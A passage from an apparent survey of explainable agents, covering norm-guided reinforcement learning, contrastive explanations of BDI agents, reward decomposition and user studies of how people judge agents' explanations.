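A taxi that has just picked someone up cannot already be at the destination, so it breaks the first obligation at once. This triggers the contrary-to-duty obligation to head there. The norms also include a permission not to be at the destination during an emergency, which overrides the default obligation.

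Now suppose that there is a hurricane, and a passenger asks the taxi to go east towards a hotel. The taxi goes west, and the passenger demands to know why. For this example, Neufeld and van Berkel removed the permission, so that the taxi has a duty to the passenger that conflicts with safety. The violations are then:

| Obligation | Going west | Going east |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | broken | broken |
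| Head for a safe place | met | broken |
| Be at the destination | broken | broken |
| Head for the destination | broken | met |
| Total violations | 3 | 3 |

Going north ties with them. The narrator therefore turns to the values, and because Safety ranks above Duty, only west remains.

The passenger is asking for a contrastive explanation, which compares the action taken with a rejected alternative, the foil. The narrator answers in two tiers, following the philosopher Ralph Johnson's account of argument. The illative tier gives the reasons that bear on each action. For going west, it lists brute facts (the taxi is moving towards safety), institutional facts (there is an emergency), deontic facts (the taxi must be at a safe place) and the number of violations (three).

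The dialectical tier explains why the reasons for going east are outweighed. It first traces each obligation to its source. The taxi had to be at a safe place because there was a hurricane, which counts as an emergency. It was not at a safe place, so it had to head for one, and it did. Because it had a passenger who had not yet reached the destination, it also had to head there, but it did not. The tier then compares the values. Going east promotes Duty but opposes Safety, going west does the reverse, and Safety ranks higher.

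The narrator prints all this as an indented list. In ordinary speech, the answer would be, "There is a hurricane, so I have to get to safety, and the shelter is this way. I also have a duty to take you to your hotel, but safety matters more." This answers the passenger's question well because it includes the duty the taxi neglected, which a list of reasons for going west would leave out.

If the permission were restored, the explanation would be simpler. The emergency would cancel the duty to be at the destination, and the duty to head there would never arise. Going west would then break one norm and going east would break two, so counting violations would be enough to rule out east. The example demonstrates the value ranking only because Neufeld and van Berkel removed the permission, which already resolved the conflict.

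The value step must also involve more than the rule given as an illustration. Under that rule, an action opposes Safety if it breaks the obligation to be at a safe place. But going west breaks that obligation too, since the taxi has not arrived yet. The program presumably checks the obligation to head for safety instead.

### The cost in deliveries

Neufeld and van Berkel trained an agent for 2 million steps and tested it over 100 episodes with and without the narrator:

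| | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations of "be at a safe place" | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations of "head for a safe place" | 6.97 | 0 |
| Average violations of "be at the destination" | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Average violations of "head for the destination" | 0.39 | 0 |

The average total fell from 20.0 to 14.2. With the narrator, the taxi always headed for a place when it was obliged to. All the remaining violations were of the two norms that require the taxi to be at a place, which it unavoidably breaks until it arrives.

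The taxi delivered far fewer passengers because it sometimes waited at a safe place until the episode ran out of time. This seems reasonable if the hurricane is dangerous, but the norms do not specify how many missed deliveries a given amount of safety is worth. Violations of "be at the destination" more than doubled, perhaps because passengers who take shelter on the way spend longer in the taxi.

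### Which choices the narrator can explain

In the hurricane, the filter left only one action, so the taxi would have gone west whatever its Q-values were. The norms, the facts and the ranking therefore explain the whole choice. The explanation is faithful because the filter used these same inputs to remove the other actions.

On a dry day with no passenger, by contrast, none of the obligations applies. Every move has zero violations, and in that case the narrator does not compare values. The agent then chooses by Q-value, and the norms cannot explain the choice, just as the wumpus agent's beliefs could not explain its preference among safe moves. An agent that follows its norms easily will spend much of its time in such situations, where the narrator explains least.

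The order of the steps can also produce a bad choice with a clear explanation. Suppose a designer adds a norm requiring the taxi to go where the passenger asks, but leaves out the permission. Going west in the hurricane now breaks four norms, while going east still breaks three. The filter keeps only east, so the taxi drives away from the shelter. Safety ranks above Duty, but the ranking only settles ties. The trace would at least help the designer find the mistake.

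If the narrator only punishes the agent during training and does not filter its actions afterwards, it can still explain a choice by listing the norms that each action breaks. But the agent chooses actions by their Q-values, so the list may justify the choice without having produced it.

In training, an agent may also learn to break a norm now to avoid breaking more of them later, for instance by crossing one dangerous area to escape several others. The narrator cannot yet explain this kind of choice. It counts only the violations in the current step, so its explanation would make the agent look less compliant than it was. Neufeld and van Berkel leave this to future work and suggest comparing how many violations the agent has learned to expect from each course of action. They also have not tested the narrator's explanations on people.

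### Comparing whole courses of action

An earlier system already compared courses of action in this way, though for an agent that plans instead of learning. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one of them. It has two rules in temporal logic, which apply to each object o:

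G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The first rule forbids shoplifting, and the second requires the robot to leave with everything. The first has higher priority, and no gain on a lower-priority rule can make up for breaking it. The robot weighs violations against each other only when the rules have the same priority. The narrator instead counts first and ranks afterwards, which is why an extra minor norm could send the taxi the wrong way.

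The robot buys the glasses and leaves. If someone asks why it did not leave with everything, the program constructs an alternative in which the robot picks up both items, pays for the watch and walks out. It compares the rule violations in the two courses of action and answers that the alternative would have broken a more important rule. The person can then ask which rule, and why breaking it would have been worse.

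If someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, the program finds that buying the watch would have been just as good. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking more important rules. The person learns from this that the rules do not explain the choice. Similarly, after saying "both moves were allowed", the narrator could add that the taxi's learned value for one of them was higher.

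The method depends on knowing exactly what each action will do. Kasenberg and colleagues assume a world without chance, and their robot calculates the best course of action directly from the rules. An RL agent usually has no model that predicts the effects of its actions exactly. If those effects were partly random, the program might also have to compare many possible outcomes for every alternative.

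In a test of the robot's answers, 89 people each read five dialogues. The dialogues used full answers, brief ones such as "The alternative was impossible", or sentences with the formulas inserted almost word for word. People rated the full answers higher than either alternative for making clear what the robot meant and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more when it gave full answers than when it recited formulas, but the gain in trust over brief answers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). These ratings show that people felt they understood the robot, but the study did not check whether they could predict what it would do.

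### Learning reasons from correction

Someone has to write the norms for both the taxi and the shopping robot. The agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with no norms and learns them when somebody corrects it. It has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People wander about and may fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

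The design follows the philosopher John Horty, who represents reasons as default rules. Each rule links a fact to the type of action that it favours:

someone is on the bridge → wait

someone is drowning → rescue them

In each state, the program finds the rules whose conditions hold and checks whether any next move fits all of them. If none does, higher-ranked rules override lower-ranked ones. The shield then allows only moves that could be the first step in doing what the remaining rules require, and the learned policy chooses among these.

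Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no ranking. Someone is drowning, and someone else is on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent picks one of the two rules at random, say the waiting rule, and the shield removes the move onto the bridge. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, then tells the agent that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule and from then on attempts a rescue in such cases.

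Before the correction, the agent could say, "I waited because someone was on the bridge," citing a rule it had applied. But if asked why it waited instead of attempting a rescue, it could only answer that it had chosen at random. After the correction, it could answer by citing the ranking.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents the first working version, with separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people and guarding against pushes. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone fell in. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which the duty to rescue conflicted with the duty not to push, so the ranking of these duties explains every push.

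The pushes may not have been necessary. Dargasz also trained an agent on a single reward that combined the delivery with both duties. That agent pushed nobody and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. Dargasz regards this as overfitting, because a real robot would not know how long a drowning person has left. When an agent of this type was moved to a changed map in another test, it carried out a rescue in only 61 of 791 episodes. The reason-based agent also needed retraining for the new map, but only in its rescue network.

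The rules also leave part of the agent's behaviour unexplained. The judge expected it to save whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network learned to go to the nearest person, because its reward came only when nobody was left in the water. In one case the agent pushed someone off the bridge on its way to a rescue and then saved that person first. The explanation "I am rescuing someone because they are drowning" would be true at every step, but it would not explain the order of the rescues, which came from the reward. As with the racing car's "turn left", a person chose the label for the action and training determined how the agent carried it out.

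Another of Dargasz's experiments may be relevant to the taxi's missed deliveries. On a map with two bridges, a person who never moved blocked the shorter route. An agent that was trained to deliver packages without the shield, and was then run with it, kept trying to enter the blocked bridge. The shield kept stopping it, so it delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. When the agent trained with the shield, it learned to use the other bridge and delivered every package. If the taxi's policy was learned without the filter, it may have had a milder form of the same problem.

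Dargasz argues that the original supervisor can only block an agent's actions, whereas a reason-based agent can also take on tasks such as a rescue. The difference is smaller with the narrator, whose obligation to head for safety sends the taxi to the shelter. But the taxi's labeller has to identify which moves lead there, while the rescue network learns the way.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, propose a more general design. They object that a fixed set of rules has to capture the full moral complexity of a situation in advance, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose system. In GRACE, a symbolic module derives the permitted types of action, the original agent chooses among them, and a guard checks the result. The original agent can be a reinforcement learner or a language model. Trial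 implementations exist for both, but GRACE has not yet been fully evaluated.

The main example is an imagined therapy assistant with rules to protect private information and to respect patients' wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The assistant does nothing, because a call for help would reveal where the patient is. After a human adviser objects, the assistant gains a rule to report foreseeable harm, and this rule ranks above the privacy rule. The patient then writes again and asks it not to intervene. The new rule and the rule to respect patients' wishes have no ranking between them, so the symbolic module permits both reporting the danger and staying silent. The module can give the reason for each option, but the language model decides whether to call for help.

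## Answering "why did you do that?" and testing the answers on people

The normative narrator explains a choice by listing the norms that bear on it. An agent with goals and plans can also cite what it wanted, believed and preferred. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an exact procedure for composing such explanations and tests them on people. Winikoff designed the procedure for agents that do not learn, but applying it to a hybrid agent shows which part of the explanation is missing when the agent chooses based on a learned value.

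### The goal-plan tree

The procedure works on a goal-plan tree, which sets out the ways in which an agent can reach a goal. The leaves are actions. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can act, and a postcondition, which the action makes true. Every other node is a goal, and its type determines what the agent does with the nodes directly below it:

| Type | What the agent does |
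|---|---|
| all | carries out all of them, in any order |
| seq | carries out all of them, in a fixed order |
| one | picks one whose condition is true |
| sone | goes through them in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition is true |
| xone | takes the only one whose condition is true, since the conditions exclude each other |

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The machine in the kitchen is free but makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a better machine in her office. A shop sells good coffee at a price. In outline, the tree is:

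```
get coffee (one)
  if a staff card is available: kitchen coffee (seq)
      get a staff card (one)
          if the agent has its own card: get own card
          if a colleague can lend one:   get colleague's card
      go to the kitchen
      get coffee
  if Ann is in her office: office coffee (seq)
      go to the office; get a pod; get coffee
  if the agent has money: shop coffee (seq)
      go to the shop; pay; get coffee
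```

BDI programs translate quite directly into such trees. Each plan for a goal becomes an option under that goal, and the plan's context becomes that option's condition. The delivery robot's lift plan and stairs plan would be two options under "deliver".

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff builds answers from desires, beliefs and valuings, three kinds of explanatory factor taken from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain their own behaviour. The desires are the goals already in the agent's program, and the beliefs are the conditions already in it. Malle's valuings include any liking or dislike, such as a fondness for snow, but in Winikoff's procedure a valuing is always a preference for one option over another.

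To answer "why did you do X?", the program collects:

1. The goals above X in the tree. It skips goals at which the agent merely picks an option, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. The beliefs that made X possible. These are the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, and the conditions of the options that led to X. The program leaves out a precondition if an earlier action was bound to bring it about.
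3. The beliefs that ruled out other options along the way.
4. A valuing for each option that was available but that the agent passed over.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. If someone asks why it got its own card, the program returns six factors:

| Factor | Kind | Why the program includes it | Still there after "instead of a colleague's card"? |
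|---|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | desire | this goal is above the action | no |
| I had my own card | belief | the action requires it | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | kitchen coffee requires it | no |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | it ruled out office coffee | no |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | valuing | both cards were available | yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | the agent also had money | no |

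All six are true, but most of them answer a question about coffee and not about cards.

### Asking "instead of what?"

Winikoff uses the second half of a contrastive question to filter the explanation. Someone who asks "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" already accepts that the agent was getting a card. The program finds the lowest node in the tree that lies above both the action and the foil (the alternative the person asked about). In this example, that node is "get a staff card". The program keeps the factors that concern the choice at that node or the path from there down to the action, and drops those from higher in the tree. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using it to borrowing one.

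The program also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. A person who asks about X suggests that X was the first thing that surprised them, so they need no explanation of what came before.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two courses of action split at the top of the tree, so the filter keeps all six factors. One of them, that Ann was out, is irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop. Further restricting the answer to factors about the foil would remove it.

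People often leave the foil unstated, in which case the program works out the answer for every valid foil and combines the answers. A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take but that could have opened a different option at some choice above X. For the staff card, the foils include going to the shop, so the combined answer again has all six factors.

To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and two to five branches at each goal. He based these sizes on a published tree for making pancakes. For every action in every tree, the program composed a full answer and a contrastive answer for each valid foil. Once the full answers had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than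 full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

The filter only removes factors, so contrastive answers cannot be longer than full ones. The useful finding is that they stay short in large trees, where a full answer would be unreadable. The conditions in the random trees had no meaning, so this test could not show whether people would want the factors that remained.

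### When a learned value picks the plan

The delivery robot took the stairs instead of a working lift because its learned values were −4.5 for the stairs plan and −7.5 for the lift plan. Suppose someone asks, "Why did you climb the stairs instead of calling the lift?" Winikoff's procedure gives three factors:

- I wanted to deliver by the stairs.
- The stairs were open.
- I preferred the stairs to the lift.

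As before, the goal and the belief do not explain why the robot chose one plan over the other. The stated preference is meant to explain this, but the program never looked up the two values. It inferred the preference from the robot not taking the lift when it was available, so the explanation only restates that the robot took the stairs.

The program would print the same sentence if the robot had chosen at random, as learners do when they explore. The robot might then take the lift, which it rates lower, and report that it preferred the lift. That report would be false if "preferred" refers to the learned values.

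When a program takes the first applicable plan in the file, the designer can use a "sone" node, and the procedure then prints no valuing. If the lift plan comes first and the robot takes the stairs, the answer is that the lift was broken, which fully explains the choice given the order of the plans. When the choice depends on a learned value, there is no such condition to cite.

Davies and Esfandiari encounter the same gap in *Ex-Plan*, using a different approach. Their program explains a BDI agent's choice from a log of its run. It finds the plan behind the action and the most similar plan that contains the foil, then lists the conditions that only the second plan requires. Next, it searches the log for the event that made each of these conditions false. In their example, a household robot orders beer instead of taking one from the fridge. The program traces this to when the robot stopped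 believing there was beer in the fridge.

For the delivery robot, the program would search for the moment when the lift stopped working and find none. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when several plans apply, the log has to record why the agent selected one, for instance because of its file order or priority. A hybrid could log its learned values at that point, but the entry would show only that −4.5 is greater than −7.5.

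A goal-plan tree also omits the steps within a learned behaviour. For Bosello's racing car, the tree would include "turn left" but not the wheel movements that carry it out, so the procedure could not answer a question about the steering.

### Giving the preference some content

*Why Bad Coffee?*, an earlier paper by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, gives content to the coffee agent's valuings by attaching a quality, a cost and a distance to each option. The designer also states which of these matters most. The agent can then explain a preference by saying that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If other attributes can outweigh quality, the agent can say that it chose the kitchen despite the worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

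These are good reasons if the agent uses the attributes to choose. A designer could attach "fast" to the robot's stairs plan in the same way, and the robot could then answer fluently even though it chose the plan by its learned values, not the label.

The content therefore has to come from the learned value itself, and one way to get it is to split the reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used an agent that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward. It chooses by the sum:

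Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The delivery robot's reward was minus the length of the trip in minutes. Suppose that a trip by lift involves 8 minutes of waiting and 2 of moving, while a trip by the stairs involves 6 minutes of moving. If the robot learns the two parts separately, its values after two trips by each route are:

| | Waiting | Moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | −6 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
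| Stairs | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The totals and the choice are the same as before, but the robot can now say, "I preferred the stairs because the lift involves a lot of waiting, and that outweighs the extra time I spend moving." The stairs are ahead by 3 because they are 6 better on waiting and 3 worse on moving.

In a BDI agent, the natural way to split the reward is by goal. If the robot earns one reward for delivering quickly and another for saving its battery, it can report which goal decided its choice and which was outweighed. The values it learns then refer to goals already in the program.

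In tasks with several steps, all the components of the split have to assume the same next action, as they do in the version of SARSA that Anderson and colleagues used. If each component took its own maximum, as in ordinary Q-learning, the components would be values for different courses of action and would not generally add up to the value the agent uses. The designer also has to choose the types of reward in advance, and each component is still a learned number with no further reason behind it.

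### What people made of the answers

The studies of explanations built from beliefs, desires and valuings all used agents that do not learn, and participants read about the agents instead of watching them act.

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues surveyed 109 people on the coffee example, asking them to read what the agent had done and rank five explanations. Two of the explanations contained only a valuing. The concrete one, such as "this coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", did well. The abstract one was only that this was the best possible coffee available. It came last in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best.

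Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. Their 74 respondents ranked five explanations of the purchase, which combined valuings, beliefs, desires and links in different ways. An explanation with a valuing had about 11 times the odds of being preferred to one without. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7. Links, such as "I needed to buy a ticket so that you could go by bus", cut the odds by 69%. However, only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length instead. The best explanation overall combined a valuing with beliefs.

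Hybrids probably shouldn't print valuings wherever they can. SAM's valuing gave specific reasons: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user. The abstract valuing did poorly in the coffee survey, which suggests that "I preferred the stairs" would do much less well than SAM's explanation.

A goal on its own may be worth little too. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that behaves unexpectedly. In one scenario, the user asks it to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first instead of the table. The reason is that the door is closed and the robot cannot open it while holding cups. Participants rated six types of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

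| The explanation contains | Average rating |
|---|---|
| the key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| the key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| only the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| only the action | 1.53 |

The kitchen robot's user had set the goal, so hearing it again added nothing. This would explain why goals were rated low there, even though desires made an explanation more popular in the SAM survey. Similarly, someone who sends the delivery robot off with a parcel would learn nothing from hearing that it is delivering a parcel.

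Wang and colleagues also asked when people want an explanation. Each additional point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). This estimate is based on 120 responses from the 33 people. The analysis appears to treat the responses as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Their own program keeps a list, for each action, of the actions that a user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the program treats it as surprising, explains it and adds it to the list. The explanation gives the conditions behind the robot's current intention and the coming steps that will change those conditions. They implemented the program in Jason but have not tested its explanations on users.

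### Full answers, short answers and none

Winikoff's 2026 experiment also compared explanations with no explanation. He recruited participants online and analysed 104 of 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Everyone read about a search-and-rescue drone and a pancake-making robot, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and the third none.

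Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had done the right thing in two of the six scenarios. They felt they understood it better in only one scenario (p = 0.04), and with six tests, a result that strong would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

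But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, in both cases slightly higher than with a full explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none (p = 0.01 for both). Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

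When all the participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly at the end, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The wording of the explanations may explain these mixed results. When the drone's battery was low and it flew to a charging station, the contrastive explanation was that it did this "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". Hardly anyone would have wondered about that. A person would more likely ask why the drone was not guiding the rescuer as it had agreed to, but the filter had removed the answer, which was that the battery was low.

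Winikoff gives a similar account of a scenario where the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake, so the explanation mentioned the spatula and left out that the first side was done. He recommends letting users name the foil.

The experiment's materials limit what it can show about the method. None of the explanations contained a valuing, the factor that Winikoff's earlier surveys had found most popular. In two of the three drone scenarios, the full explanation gave the drone's task as guiding a rescuer when it was actually delivering supplies. This may have lowered trust in the group that read full explanations. All the actions were sensible, so the experiment could not show whether an explanation helps people notice a bad action.

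### Studies with trained agents

Other researchers have tested explanations of agents that learned their behaviour. In Alabdulkarim's grid study, sentences about dangerous objects seemed more useful than Q-values. Several other studies tested split rewards, the method that could give a hybrid's valuings some content.

In a laboratory study by Anderson and colleagues, 124 students with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game that it had learned over 30,000 games. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw bars showing the agent's value for each of six types of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the values. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

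Afterwards, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Students who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Those who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, also scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.01).

The bars also showed a fault in the agent that its total values would have hidden. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes hit friendly targets while exploring during training. Only eight students noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

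No group became better at predicting what the agent would do over the 14 decisions. On three of the decisions, students with both displays did worst and students with neither did best. Students with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One student who had both complained that it was hard to find the main factor among all the maps and bars.

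*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested whether split rewards help people work out an agent's priorities, and reports that they did in both a driving simulation and Pac-Man. Adding clips of important moments did not improve on split rewards alone, except perhaps when an agent weighted two types of reward almost equally.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined split rewards with a different addition. They trained three agents to drive on a motorway, each with its own preferences for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. A video showed what the agent did next to what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual for several steps. Participants had to say which of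 two types of reward an agent cared about more. The first study had 115 people in four groups, and in the second, 49 people tried all three explanations:

| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected clips only | 31% | not tested | 5.40 |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Split values | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
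| Video and split values | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than anything else tested in both studies. This is good evidence that split values can help people understand a learned preference, especially when they can also see what the alternative would have led to. The combination would suit the delivery robot, which could show the wait for the lift alongside its two columns of numbers.

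The agents in these studies had no beliefs, plans or commitments. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) comes closer to a hybrid. Its agent plays Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. A learned policy called the manager selects one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and other learned policies carry it out. The agent announces its subtask with messages like "I want to put onion in pot".

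The 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds with the agent. Fourteen received no messages, fourteen read them on the screen and ten heard them. Players without messages scored 125 points on average and those with messages scored 114, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.51) that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Those who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points a round, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who got none, but these differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha say that their study was too small to detect effects of this size. Nearly all the participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed less help.

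The manager chooses a subtask again at every step, so the agent sometimes dropped one halfway, and players saw it do something other than what it had just announced. A message such as "I want to put onion in pot" was true when the agent sent it, but the agent was not committed to finishing the subtask. A larger study would not fix this, but a BDI agent that kept to its intentions would give its partner something more reliable to plan around. The messages also gave no reasons for what the agent was doing, so the study provides little evidence about "why" answers.

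None of these studies tested an agent that has written beliefs and plans and also learns which plan to choose. It is still unknown whether explanations of such an agent help anyone.

### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

In Amitai and colleagues' second study, participants performed best with the combination of video and split values, but 53% ranked it last. The favourite, chosen by 57%, was the video alone, which gave the worst results. Participants always saw the combination last, so tiredness may have lowered its ranking. But in the first study, where each person saw only one kind of explanation, the group that saw only the clips also had the highest average satisfaction and the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

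One likely reason is that people notice at once that two displays take more effort to read than one, while the benefit shows up only when they have to answer questions. A participant who called the combination too confusing may well have found it hard to read and still answered better with it.

People may also lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations, which people can use to make better decisions, with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. The participants knew little about the topic, which was how to get the most from US Social Security. They were satisfied with the placebic explanations too, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to how well they did on tests. Test performance was a better way to identify the actionable explanations than satisfaction was.

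*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation in how satisfied people were or how well they thought the agent had explained itself. This suggests that a survey is a poor way to detect an empty explanation, though the study may have missed a small difference.

An explanation may also rightly lower people's opinion of an agent. The students who noticed that the strategy agent gave too much weight to the risk of hitting its own side had found a real flaw. If the researchers had measured only trust, the reward bars might have looked like a failure.

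Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to measure how well an explanation helps people do things such as find an agent's faults or work with the agent, and to use people's opinions as a supplement. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial of this kind with 70 people, designed to measure how accurately they recognise why an agent failed.

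This is especially important for hybrids, because "I preferred the stairs" is close to a placebic explanation. Many people might accept it because it is grammatical, relevant and accompanied by a true goal and a true belief. The split values are better, but they can mislead people in a way that only a prediction test would reveal. Someone who hears that the robot avoids the lift because of the waiting will probably expect it to take the lift when the lobby is empty. But if the robot has learned a single value for each plan, regardless of how busy the lobby is, it will still take the stairs.

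## Describing a policy that has already been trained

Adding beliefs, goals or norms to an agent requires access to its program and often more training. Someone who buys a delivery robot with sealed software cannot access the program or retrain the robot. Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and fits a description to its behaviour, using goals or rules that a person can read. This explanation is post hoc because the description played no part in the robot's choices.

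### Intentions from a record of behaviour

A policy graph is a statistical summary of a log of states and actions. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, extended such graphs to cover goals. A person supplies predicates for describing states, such as "the robot is on the stairs", and a list of desires that the agent might have. Each desire pairs a set of states with an action worth taking in them, for example handing over the parcel at the right door. The program then works in four steps:

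1. It translates every recorded state into the predicates, so that states with the same description become one.
2. It counts which action the agent took in each state and which state followed, and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. It works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil a desire, to find the probability of fulfilling it from every other state. This probability is the intention value.
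4. It attributes the intention to the agent wherever the value reaches a commitment threshold, which the user chooses.

Suppose the delivery robot in the log leaves the lobby by the stairs 80% of the time and otherwise goes to its charger, which ends the trip. From the stairs it reaches the right door 90% of the time, and there it always hands over the parcel.

| State | Intention value for "deliver" |
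|---|---|
| At the door | 1 |
| On the stairs | 0.9 |
| In the lobby | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributes an intention to deliver in all three states. If someone asks why the robot went to the stairs, the answer is that it did so to help make the delivery, as this raised the probability from 0.72 to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the program would attribute no intention in the lobby. A higher threshold makes the attributions more dependable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

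An intention in this sense is a forecast. The graph does not show that the robot has settled on delivering, which Bratman's theory would require. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, warn that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, since some may have no explicit ones. They defend the practice because people attribute intentions anyway, and the graph at least lets people check their guesses against recorded events.

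### Fitting the graph to Overcooked players

The 2024 tests used Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with 1,500 recorded episodes for each graph. The researchers proposed three kinds of desire: serving soup, putting the first onion in an empty pot, and adding an onion to a pot that already had one. They set the threshold at 0.5.

In a kitchen with a counter between the two cooks, one agent trained with PPO had an attributed intention 77% of the time and a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, the agents that specialised in serving soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared to be idle for most of the game. The PPO agent's partner in the divided kitchen could not reach the pots or the serving area, so none of the proposed desires fitted it, and someone would have had to add one that did, such as "put an onion on the counter".

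The 91% is calculated from the graph's own probabilities, not by counting fulfilled intentions in new games. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also ran a more demanding check, in which the graph played the game by choosing actions with the recorded frequencies. In the divided kitchen, replacing the PPO agent with its graph lowered the pair's score of 395 by about 20 points. Another agent, trained with an imitation of a human player, scored 108 with that partner. Its graph scored zero with the simplest set of predicates, but did as well as the agent once the predicates included the partner's position. Yet the intention measures hardly differed between the sets of predicates, so a graph can score well on them without capturing what the policy responds to.

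In one game, the same agent stood by the serving area with soup in its hands and an onion on the counter in front of it. It kept trying to interact with the onion and turning around. A user would most want an explanation for behaviour like this, but the graph offered none because the state did not occur in the recorded episodes.

Gaps in the attributed intentions can also be useful. Earlier in that game, the agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. The researchers looked closer and found that both pots held finished soup while the partner was failing to pass a plate.

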